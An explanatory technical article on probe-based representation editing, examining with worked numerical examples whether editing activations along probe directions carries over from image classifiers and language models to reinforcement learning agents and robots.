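# Whether probe-based representation editing generalises from image classifiers to reinforcement learning agents

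## Background: probes, edits, classifiers and agents

Probe-based representation editing changes the behaviour of a trained neural network without retraining it. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input, such as whether a picture shows an animal, from the intermediate numbers the network computes. The researcher then alters those numbers until the probe's prediction changes, and lets the network finish its computation. Researchers first developed the technique on image classifiers and language models, and since 2022 they have also applied it to agents, which act step by step in a game, a simulator or the physical world. How much of its success with classifiers carries over to agents depends partly on experimental results and partly on how one defines generalisation.

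### Networks, probes and edits

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, which many papers call a "representation". In a plain feed-forward network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so a researcher can split the network after any layer *k*. The layers up to *k* compute the activation *z* from the input, and the later layers compute the output from *z* alone. Changing *z* therefore changes the only input the later layers receive.

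*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) motivates the technique with a self-driving car whose network takes in sensor data and outputs throttle control. The network fails to detect a nearby car. A person watching the road can see that car but can't tell the network about it, because the network accepts images and wasn't trained to accept spoken warnings. But if training has led the network to encode "there is another car nearby" somewhere in its activations, the person could insert that information there, bypassing the faulty perception.

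A linear probe finds the place. It multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, then adds up the products and a constant: score = *w* · *z* + *b*. Training on many activations, each labelled with whether a car really was near, sets *w* and *b* so that the score tends to be positive when a car was near and negative when it was not. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The comparison fits because they trained their probes separately and made sure that measuring never altered the network.

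An example with made-up numbers shows how a measurement turns into an edit. The layer in this example outputs only three numbers (real layers output hundreds or thousands), and for the scene with the undetected car they are (0.2, 1.0, −0.5). The probe has the weights (2, −1, 1) and the constant 0.5, so its score is 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.6, which means "no car near". The person knows that a car is near, and adds 0.2 times the weight vector to the activation. This gives (0.6, 0.8, −0.3), and the score becomes 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.6, which means "car near". The remaining layers then compute the throttle from the new activation, with their weights unchanged. The weight vector is the direction of this edit and 0.2 is its strength. A probe that is a network of several layers has no single weight vector, so the researcher moves the activation in many small steps and computes a new direction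 at each step.

The edit is calculated to flip the probe's output, but this doesn't guarantee any change in the throttle. If the later layers compute the throttle from roughly the same combination of numbers as the probe, the car slows down. If they ignore that combination, the car drives on, however accurate the probe is. A property that a probe can read is called decodable, but the network doesn't necessarily use it.

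### Classifiers and agents

An image classifier maps one image to one label. It is trained by supervised learning, which adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label supplied with each training image. The network that Tucker and colleagues edited sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. The label it outputs for one image does not affect which image comes next.

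Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as working in a loop. It keeps an internal state, its policy maps that state to an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and the agent updates its state and acts again. One complete run is an episode. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what happens, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the episode. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts this with supervised learning, because the environment does not tell the agent which action would have been best. In Tucker and colleagues' driving simulation, cars earned a positive reward for getting through a junction safely and nothing for a collision, and had to learn from these rewards when to stop and when to go.

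*Dive into Deep Learning* points out that one can recast a classifier as a reinforcement learning agent with one action for each class. Its episodes last a single step, and the arithmetic of an edit is the same for both. In an agent that acts over many steps, however, an edit also affects later inputs. In a driving agent, for example, a changed activation changes the throttle, which changes the car's position a moment later, and so the next observation and activation. The person making the edits must then decide again whether to intervene. Evaluation also differs. Researchers can check a classifier's output against a label, but a single touch of the brake usually has no correct value to compare it with, so they measure the agent's success rate, the share of episodes in which it completes its task.

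Some of the agents in later sections, especially the robots, learned mainly by imitation rather than from reward. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that the demonstrator is often a person operating the robot remotely. This training resembles a classifier's, with the demonstrated action in place of the label, but the trained policy is used as an agent and has an agent's problems. According to *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, a small error such as a misaligned grasp can bring the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, so a policy that imitates accurately may still fail at the task. Successful edits to these robots are good evidence about agents but only indirect evidence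 about reinforcement learning, because a network trained to copy actions need not encode the same properties as one trained to earn reward.

### The 2022 claim and its ancestry

Tucker and colleagues apply their method to what they call human-assisted decision-making. Agents train without people. At test time, a person contributes an observation, and the problem is to combine it with the agent's own observation and existing policy to produce a new action that earns more reward. The person supplies information and does not control the agent, so someone who reports an obstacle to a moving agent need not know where it is going, since the rest of the policy still handles that. In each test, the researchers trained a network, froze it, trained a probe on its activations, and then edited those activations. They tested the image classifier, the road junction and a grid world in which a "parent"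 agent has to find a "child". The edits raised the classifier's accuracy modestly and removed most of the failures that the researchers had caused by corrupting the agents' observations. Tucker and colleagues conclude that these tests demonstrate "the wide applicability of our approach". That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because the networks were small, the worlds were simple, and the researchers knew exactly which fact was missing each time.

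Probe-based representation editing grew out of two lines of research, neither of which began with agents. One studied image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how much a classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for pictures of striped things from those for random pictures, and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the direction for "striped". They then calculated how fast the zebra score changes as a zebra picture's activation moves a tiny distance along that direction, and reported the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises. Any set of pictures yields some vector, even a meaningless one, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only the directions with consistent results. This measures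 how sensitive the score is to very small changes in the activations, and the researchers did not set out to correct the classifier's answers with it.

In the other line of research, on language models, researchers did start to correct answers. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied a network that processes a sentence word by word and has to predict a verb that agrees with its subject, even when other nouns come between them. They paused the network just after the subject, used a probe to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, moved the activations one step towards the correct answer, and let the network continue. It then preferred the right verb form in 85.4% of sentences, up from 78.1%. As with the unseen car, the correct fact came from outside the network.

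Two later studies edited the representations inside BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to find out how it uses grammar. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained linear probes one after another and deleted the direction each one found, until no new probe could beat guessing the most common label. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the damage came from losing that information in particular. A probe could also tell where phrases start with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting this information did not reduce word prediction accuracy.

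Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, rewrote information in a model's activations instead of deleting it. They took sentences with two possible structures, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where "was" and "were" both fit, and changed the activations in many small steps until a probe's output matched one structure or the other. The standard BERT model appeared to use syntax when it chose the missing word. A version trained further to answer questions apparently did not, even though probes could detect syntax in its activations very well. The 2022 paper applies this stepwise method, including its multi-layer probes, to classifiers and agents.

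*Understanding RL Vision* describes an early example of editing an agent, in which a game-playing agent's weights were changed by hand to blind it to certain hazards, with little other effect on how it played. This alters the network permanently, whereas a probe-based edit alters one activation at a time. In 2023 Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider practice of reading and controlling activations in *Representation Engineering*, mainly with large language models in view. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) have since studied agents trained by reinforcement learning more fully in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They probed an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, found its plans in the activations and changed its behaviour by editing those activations.

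### Four senses of "generalises"

The claim that a method generalises from classifiers to agents can mean four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Later sections test the method in each sense.

The weakest version of the claim is that a researcher can run the procedure on an agent at all. This requires access to the activations, a probe, and examples labelled for the property of interest. Practically every neural network allows the first two, but labels are sometimes awkward to obtain. Bush and colleagues, for example, probed for the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, so they could label a square only after the agent had finished the episode.

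The claim that an edit changes behaviour in the intended way is stronger than the claim that a probe can read a concept. In BERT, a probe read phrase boundaries easily, but the model's word predictions did not depend on them. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probe weights to push a frozen robot policy towards success, and they warn that a direction which separates successful episodes from failed ones does not necessarily cause success. An edit also has to beat a random push of the same size, a control that Elazar and colleagues included in their study, because any sufficiently large disturbance changes what a network does.

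Reusing the method also raises the question of whether the same layer, form of probe and size of edit will work again. The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the best one to edit. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in one language model that also handles images and sound, probes were most accurate at layer 27 while edits had most effect at layer 20. Tucker and colleagues took up to 600 small steps per image with their classifier and 50 steps at each moment of driving. Lei and colleagues chose the edit strength separately for every robot task and determined by trial whether to move along the probe's direction or against it.

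In the most demanding sense of generalisation, a single learned direction must keep working on new inputs, in new states of the environment or on new tasks. A method that works everywhere, but only after a fresh probe is trained each time, can do well on the previous test and badly on this one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent in mazes containing a piece of cheese. Subtracting a certain vector from the activations makes the agent ignore the cheese, and a vector computed in one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two tiles of its original position. (The vector came from comparing activations with and without cheese, not from a probe, but the question of transfer is the same.) In language models, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that such vectors often transfer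 well, but that for several properties reasonable changes to the wording of the prompt broke them. A single direction can fail even within one sentence, whereas an agent's episode can run to hundreds of steps. When Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each word position, the probe for the subject's position did poorly at the positions after it, because the network encoded singular and plural differently once it had moved past the subject.

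## Training the probe

### The procedure

To train a probe, a researcher first freezes the network, because stored activations would stop matching it if its weights changed. They then choose a layer and a property, run many inputs through the network, and store each activation *z* with a label *y*, 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. For their classifier, Tucker and colleagues took activations from the third of six layers and labelled each image as animal or vehicle. For the driving agent, they used the second layer and recorded whether another car was next to the junction. In the grid world, the parent's probes predicted which of the surrounding cells held obstacles, and the child's probes predicted the child's own position.

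The usual way to fit a linear probe to these pairs is logistic regression. It turns the probe's score into a probability that the property is present:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *z* + *b*)))

A score of zero gives a probability of 50%. In the earlier example of the undetected car, the original score of −0.6 corresponds to a 35% probability that a car is near, and the edited score of 0.6 to 65%. Fitting finds the *w* and *b* that minimise the average penalty, which is −log *p* for an example that has the property and −log(1 − *p*) for one that lacks it. If an example has the property, the penalty is 0.69 when the probe gives a probability of 50% and 4.6 when it gives 1%, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. If a property has more than two possible values, each value gets its own weight vector.

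The probe then has to be tested on examples that were not used to fit it. Accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that a probe works, because an activation usually contains far more numbers than there are examples, so some weighted sum will separate almost any two groups. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on 100 images each, and every probe classified its own training images perfectly. Perfect separation also leaves the weights undetermined. Multiplying *w* and *b* by a larger constant always lowers the penalty, so only the direction of *w* is meaningful, and different fitting algorithms can find different directions. Since an edit moves the activation along that direction, two probes that look equally accurate can produce different edits. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights, which at least gives the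 fit a single solution.

Finally, the researcher repeats this for other layers to find where the property is easiest to read. Choosing the best of many layers on the test data inflates the reported accuracy, so the researcher needs a separate set of examples for making that choice.

Tucker and colleagues also trained their probes with dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero at each training step. A network may store the same fact twice, and the probe may then rely on one copy while the later layers rely on the other. Dropout was meant to make the probe use every copy. The team had some evidence of duplication in the parent agent's memory of 128 numbers. They estimated that each half carried about 0.7 nats (a unit of information) about nearby obstacles, and that both halves together carried only 0.8.

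### Labels for images and labels for agents

Labels for images come from people or existing datasets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took theirs from Broden, a collection in which annotators have marked which pixels belong to which object. These labels describe the image, so they hold for any network that processes it. To train a probe on an agent, the researcher can label a fact about the current state, the agent's future behaviour, or the outcome of the episode.

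Present-state labels are the closest to image labels. They need no annotation in a simulator, because the program already tracks where everything is. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used them on agents that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to their actions. In simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, the probes' error on positions was mostly 0 to 7% of their error with shuffled labels. For velocities the figure was 3 to 22%, and it was clearly higher for agents that saw only images, which had to infer speed from several frames.

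A probe trained on present-state labels can show whether the network has encoded a fact and when it has the fact wrong, which a person correcting an agent needs to know. It can't show whether the network computed the fact or copied it from the input. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, avoided this problem by hiding the state from the agent. In one task the agent and a random process both add symbols to a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent earns a reward only if the final number of 1s is even. The agent sees each symbol but not the running count. Networks trained directly to report the hidden state did so perfectly, which showed they had the capacity to encode it. When agents were trained with a weak reinforcement learning algorithm, the probe beat constant guessing by only one or two percentage points. With a stronger algorithm the margin rose to between 13 and 20 points,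 still far below the possible margin of about 46. A classifier's labels train it to encode whatever separates its classes, but a reward at the end of an episode may not train an agent to encode even a very useful fact, and a fact that isn't encoded can't be probed or edited.

Labels for future behaviour, such as the box pushes in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban study, can only be assigned after the episode ends. A probe trained on them can show that the activations carry information about later actions, but this doesn't by itself show that the agent has a plan. In a predictable environment, a fixed policy's next moves follow from the current state, so a good enough predictor could work them out without looking inside the agent.

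Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much access to an agent's internals improves predictions of its behaviour. They trained predictors on an agent's next five moves in Sokoban and counted a prediction as correct only if all five moves were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches through possible futures before each move, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor also saw the line of play that the search had visited most. For two agents without an explicit search, access to the activations helped only moderately. Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for that gain: the activations may store a plan, or they may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Prediction accuracy isn't enough to tell which is right. Future-behaviour labels are also of limited use for correcting an agent. If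 a car fails to see another car and drives on, its label is "drives on", which describes the mistake but contains no information about the missed car.

Outcome labelling gives every step of an episode the same label, based on how the episode ended. These labels are easy to produce because nobody has to work out which fact mattered, but they are imprecise. If a robot drops a cup at step 90, the 89 good steps before it are also labelled "failure". And when some tasks are harder than others, a probe can predict failure by recognising the task.

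Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied failure prediction for language models that act as agents, mostly on programming tasks. They scored predictors by AUROC, the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the predictor gives the failed run the higher risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Their example has two tasks, one solved in nine attempts out of ten and the other in one out of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, without looking at the run, scores 0.90 over all twenty runs but exactly 0.5 within either task. On a collection of about 80,000 runs, the same method scored 0.945 overall and still 0.5 within tasks.

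The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations of two models at points up to the tenth turn of a run. Within tasks, the probes averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The probes could pick up a signal when there was one, since they scored 1.000 when the researchers planted a number that gave the outcome away. The activations also encoded the length of the run so far and the software project almost perfectly. The researchers may still have missed a weak signal, because with one of the models they could reliably detect only scores above about 0.55, and failures do become easier to predict later in a run. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the success-and-failure probes that researchers train on robots. If such a probe has mostly learned which tasks are easy, editing along its direction may push the activations towards those of an easy task rather than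 those of success at the current one.

### Which states enter the data

A researcher who probes an image classifier chooses the images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used equal numbers with and without each object, so guessing is right 50% of the time. An agent's data come from its episodes, so its policy determines which states they include. An agent that drives well is seldom about to crash, so recordings of its driving contain few examples of the moments before a crash, which matter most.

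A probe can look better than it is when the agent visits some states much more often than others. If an agent spends 80% of its time in one state, a probe that always names that state is 80% accurate. Allchin therefore reports the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes: (accuracy − accuracy of the most common answer) / (1 − accuracy of the most common answer). A probe with 90% accuracy there closes half the gap. Bush and colleagues, whose agent never pushes a box off most squares, used a score that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. Correcting for the most common answer doesn't remove the influence of the policy. When Allchin took the probe's data from random play instead of the agent's own play, the share of the gap closed on a counting task with five states fell from 0.48 to 0.26. Ten of 153 randomly generated tasks passed the threshold of 0.5 on the agent's own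 play but failed it on random play.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also collected their evaluation data with a random policy, running 1,000 episodes of 100 steps to cover a broad range of states. Random play has its own bias, because it rarely reaches situations that require skill, such as the last moves of a difficult puzzle, and it includes many that the trained agent would never meet. A probe intended for editing has to be accurate in the states where someone will use it, and these may be uncommon in both kinds of data.

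Neighbouring steps are also nearly identical. If a researcher shuffles all the recorded steps and sets a fifth aside for testing, almost every test step has a near-copy in the training data, and the probe can score well by matching copies. The researcher therefore has to put each whole episode in either the training or the test set. Allchin split episodes 70 to 30, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider 80 to 20. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) splits one probe's data by individual rows, and notes that the result shows that position is decodable but does not measure generalisation to new episodes.

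The size of the error varies a great deal. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports probes that explained a median of 98.6% of the variation in a slowly changing quantity under a random split and 97.6% on separate sequences, a negligible difference. The problem can also arise with images if they are frames of a film. In *The Frame-Level Leakage Trap* (2026), a network that separates an object's own colour from the lighting scored 17.65 decibels with a random split of frames and 16.16 on unseen scenes (higher is better). Training on the earlier part of each scene and testing on the later part gave 17.28, so splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation. Leakage can also lower a score. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) stores its examples as near-identical pairs with opposite labels. Dividing pairs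 between the training and test sets gave 24% accuracy, well below chance, while a proper split gave 56%. Someone comparing layers with such scores could easily pick the wrong one.

Splitting by episode isn't always enough, because a probe can score well by memorising a puzzle or task that appears on both sides of the split. Bush and colleagues tested on levels that were not in the training set, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side. The number of steps also overstates how much data there is, since ten thousand steps from twenty episodes contain only twenty outcomes.

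### Checks on the probe's accuracy

Even on properly separated data, a probe's high accuracy may not come from the network's training. One check is to train the same probe on the raw input. If it does as well there, the network may have done nothing to make the property available. Bush and colleagues' probes did far better on activations than on the raw board. *Chameleon* (2026) trains the same linear probe on a robot policy's current input and on its memory, at moments when the current view does not determine the right action, as in a shell game, so only the memory can contain the answer. The held-out data included only 30 such moments for the shell game, so a few lucky guesses could shift the score noticeably.

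Another check replaces the trained network with an untrained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in ELMo, a language model that computes a list of numbers for each word in its context. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network given the same word vectors. Random weights scramble the input but mostly preserve its information, and the part of speech of most words can be guessed from the word alone.

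Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own capacity to memorise. The task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence, so a probe can score well only by recognising words and remembering their tags. Shuffling the labels example by example doesn't measure this, because nothing a probe memorises that way helps on new data. It does reveal leaks, because a probe trained on shuffled labels should score no better than chance. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it was barely more accurate but much better at memorising. The second layer of ELMo gave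 a slightly less accurate linear probe than the first (96.6%) but a more selective one (31.4). Selectivity matters for Tucker and colleagues' driving agent because they used three-layer probes, which can memorise much more than linear ones. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not reliably make such probes more selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the control may be trivial and unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one probe was the least selective when measured with control tasks, although other tests had indicated the opposite, and concluded that random labels don't guarantee that the representation has no information about the control task. With agents, a researcher must also decide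 what takes the place of a word. A natural choice is to give each distinct board position a random label, but few positions recur in a large environment, so the probe has little to memorise.

### What an accurate probe may be reading

A probe can pass all of these checks and still have learned the wrong property, if the network encodes another feature that usually occurs with the intended one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran the probe on more images without the object until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing it. They used those 50 images as the positive examples for a second probe, which was therefore trained without any images of the object. On 200 held-out images, half with the object, the ordinary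 probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74%.

The two probes for each object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between their weight vectors (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). The ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Part of the 0.62 comes from the design, since the ordinary probe selected the images used to train the other one. The 74% accuracy is harder to explain this way, because it shows that features of pictures without horses are enough to identify most pictures with horses.

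Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. Some of that drop may come from the artificial look of the composite images, which could disturb the network as well as the probe. However, the accuracy of probes they had trained with masks marking the object's pixels fell only from 63% to 59%, so much of the ordinary probes' accuracy probably depended on the background. Visualisations of the ordinary probe for "car" showed roads and vegetation as well as cars. An edit along that probe's direction would add some road and vegetation along with the car.

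An agent's policy can create correlations in the probe's training data. If a driving agent brakes whenever another car is near, then "a car is near" and "about to brake" are true at the same steps, and more recordings of the same behaviour won't help the probe distinguish them. An edit along the resulting direction might well slow the car, but the researcher would not know whether the edit had made the agent represent a nearby car or had only triggered the brakes. To separate the two, the data must include steps where the agent brakes for some other reason, or fails to brake when a car is near.

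## Turning a probe into an edit

A trained probe gives every activation a score. Turning the probe into an edit requires a rule for changing the activation so that the score changes, and four rules are common. A two-number example is enough to compare them. Suppose a layer outputs *z* = (2, 1), and a linear probe for "a car is near" has the weights *w* = (3, 4) and the constant *b* = −20. The score is 6 + 4 − 20 = −10, a confident "no car", even though a car is near.

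### Four ways to move an activation

The simplest rule adds a fixed multiple of the weights:

*z*′ = *z* + *αw*

With a strength *α* of 0.2, the activation becomes (2.6, 1.8) and the score rises to −5, which still means "no car". The score always rises by *α* times the sum of the squared weights, written ‖*w*‖², which here is 9 + 16 = 25. The same strength can therefore be a large push with one probe and a tiny one with another, so many researchers first rescale the weights to length 1. The addition is also the same wherever the activation starts, so the push that is too small here would raise a score of +2 to +7, although the probe already classified that scene correctly.

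Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, calculate the smallest change that brings the score to a chosen target. Adding a vector to the activation changes the score by that vector's product with *w*. Any part of the vector at right angles to *w* makes the edit longer without affecting the score, so the shortest edit lies entirely along *w*. If *s* is the current score and *t* the target, then

*z*′ = *z* + ((*t* − *s*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

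Raising the score from −10 to +5 means adding 15/25 = 0.6 times the weights to the activation, which gives (3.8, 3.4). A score of +5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Cheng and Amo Alonso used the formula on language models, for example to keep toxic wording out of generated text. They set a range of acceptable scores, left the activation alone if its score was inside the range, and otherwise moved it just to the edge. The formula guarantees the probe's score, but guaranteeing anything about the text itself requires further assumptions, which they describe as rigid.

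In the 2022 method, Tucker and colleagues don't calculate the shift in advance. They take the penalty used to train the probe, usually called its loss *L*, hold the probe's weights fixed, and change the activation in small steps that reduce the loss:

*z*′ ← *z*′ − *δ* ∇*L*(*z*′, *y*′)

Here *y*′ is the answer the person wants the probe to give, such as "car near", and *δ* is the step size. The gradient ∇*L* lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the activation increases, so a step against it lowers the loss. The 2022 paper prints this formula with a plus sign, which would raise the loss and make the probe more certain of the wrong answer. The experiments evidently subtracted the gradient, because the team used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard optimiser that does so. They stopped after a set number of steps or once the loss fell below 0.001.

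For a linear probe, the gradient always lies along the weights. Changing the activation changes the score at the rate *w*, and changing the score changes the loss −log *p* at the rate −(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probe's probability for "car near". Multiplying the two gives

∇*L* = −(1 − *p*) *w*

If the desired answer is "no car", the gradient is *pw* instead. Since *p* is a single number, the gradient is always a multiple of *w*, so the gradient method moves the activation along the same line as the two formulas above, but by a different distance. In the example, with a step size of 0.1, each of the first three steps raises the score by about 2.5, and the fifth takes it past zero to 1.2. The steps then shrink as *p* approaches 1, and reaching +5 takes about sixty steps. A loss of 0.001 corresponds to a score of about 6.9, which is even further along the line. Tucker and colleagues' optimiser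 also carried over part of each earlier step, which speeds this up but keeps the activation on the same line.

Another optimiser can move the activation off that line. In the 2021 study of BERT, Tucker and colleagues used Adam, which divides each neuron's step by the recent size of that neuron's gradients. With a linear probe, this cancels the sizes of the weights but keeps their signs, so every neuron moves equally far. In the example, the activation would move along (1, 1) instead of (3, 4) and reach a score of +5 at about (4.1, 3.1). The two end points are close because the two weights are similar, but they would be far apart in a layer where a few neurons have large weights and thousands have tiny ones.

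The last rule, projection, removes a property instead of setting it. It subtracts the part of the activation that lies along *w*:

*z*′ = *z* − ((*w* · *z*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

In the example, *w* · *z* is 10, so the edit subtracts 0.4 times the weights and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum is now 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and the score equals the constant, −20. Every activation gets this same score after projection, so the probe's output no longer distinguishes between scenes. However, −20 is a stronger "no car" score than the original −10. To make the probe undecided, a researcher can instead use the smallest-shift formula with a target of zero, which gives (3.2, 2.6).

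Projection can show whether a network uses a property, but it can't add information to an agent's representation, such as the presence of a car. A single projection also tends to leave some of the property behind, so Elazar and colleagues had to repeat it in BERT. Even after repeated projection, linear probes can often recover the property at a later layer (*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, 2024).

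Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removing a property with rewriting it. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". An edit should change whether the activation encodes the subject as singular or plural, without changing the encoded number of "keys". To test this, they trained a second set of probes on separate data. They called an edit complete if it moved the output of the second probe for the subject all the way to the desired answer, and selective if it didn't change the output of the second probe for the other noun. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) Their reliability score combines the two, so an edit that does nothing scores close to zero. At every layer, rewriting the subject's number was more reliable than deleting it, and the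 more reliable edits also changed BERT's verb choices more. The study covers one language model and one point of grammar, but its results favour rewriting, the kind of edit a person correcting an agent would need.

### Why an accurate probe can give a useless edit

All four rules control the probe's score. What happens to the network's output depends on a second vector, the gradient *g* of that output, which lists how fast the output rises as each number in the activation increases. For a small edit along *w*,

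change in output ≈ *α* (*g* · *w*)

This product, without the *α*, is the quantity that Kim and colleagues calculated for stripes and zebras. If it is zero, the edit doesn't change the output, and if it is negative, the output moves the wrong way. Suppose the later layers compute the throttle as 4 times the first number minus 3 times the second. The original activation (2, 1) gives 8 − 3 = 5, and the edited activation (3.8, 3.4) gives 15.2 − 10.2 = 5. The edit changes the probe's output from a firm "no car" to a firm "car near", but the throttle stays the same because its weights (4, −3) are at right angles to the probe's direction (3, 4).

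The formula holds only for small edits, because the later layers aren't linear. If an output stays at zero until the first number exceeds 3 and then rises with it, its gradient at (2, 1) is zero, so the formula predicts no effect. But raising the first number to 3.8 makes the output positive. A large edit can therefore work where a small one fails, though it is also more likely to disturb something else.

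A probe's weights can fail to match the output's gradient when neurons carry duplicate information, which is the reason Tucker and colleagues gave for using dropout. Suppose two neurons both equal +1 when a car is near and −1 when none is. A probe with the weights (2, 0) and no constant reads only the first neuron and is always right, but the later layers use the second neuron to control braking. If the agent fails to detect a nearby car, its activation is (−1, −1), and raising the probe's score from −2 to +2 changes this to (1, −1). The second neuron is still −1, so the agent doesn't brake. The probe's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same scores on real activations.

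Dropout breaks this tie. Suppose each neuron has an even chance of being set to zero during training. Four cases are then equally likely: both neurons survive, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. For a scene with a car, the weights (2, 0) give scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0 in these cases, with an average loss of 0.41. The weights (1, 1) give 2, 1, 1 and 0, with an average loss of 0.36. (Dropout code usually also scales up the surviving inputs, which doesn't change the ranking.) Training therefore favours the spread-out weights. With these weights, the edit that takes the score from −2 to +2 changes the activation from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which is exactly the activation for a nearby car, so the agent brakes.

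Exact copies are an easy case, which a penalty on squared weights can handle as well as dropout, since the squares of (1, 1) add up to 2 and those of (2, 0) add up to 4. The harder and more realistic case is a network that stores one clear copy of a fact and one faint or noisy copy. A probe will rely mostly on the clear copy, whether or not the later layers do, but dropout at least forces it to learn something from the other.

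Tucker and colleagues estimated that each half of the parent agent's memory held 0.7 nats of information and the whole held 0.8, which gives a redundancy of 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 nats. Redundancy would be 0 if the halves shared no information and 0.7 if they were copies, so the memory was close to storing everything twice. The team also found positive redundancy in the child agent and in the driving agents.

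The figures come from training a network to raise a lower bound on the information, so each may be too low, and the difference between them could be wrong in either direction. Shared information also doesn't show that the probe and the later layers rely on different copies, which the argument requires. In the experiments, dropout raised the image classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point but made no significant difference to the driving agent at rates up to 0.8, despite the redundancy in the agent.

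### Separating two groups and moving between them

A probe can use the same neurons as the later layers and still point in a poor direction for an edit. Its weights are the best way to tell two groups of activations apart. An edit has to turn a member of one group into something like a member of the other, and for that the natural vector is the shift between the groups. Suppose neuron 1 responds both to nearby cars and to sunlight, while neuron 2 responds only to sunlight:

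| Scene | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, no car | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, no car | 5 | 5 |
| Dark, car near | 1 | 0 |
| Bright, car near | 6 | 5 |

Sunlight adds the same noise to both neurons. Neuron 1 alone can't identify the scenes with cars, because it is higher for a bright empty road than for a dark road with a car. Subtracting neuron 2 cancels the sunlight, so a probe with weights (2, −2) and constant −1 scores +1 whenever a car is near and −1 otherwise. The two weights are equal in size, although neuron 2 doesn't respond to cars.

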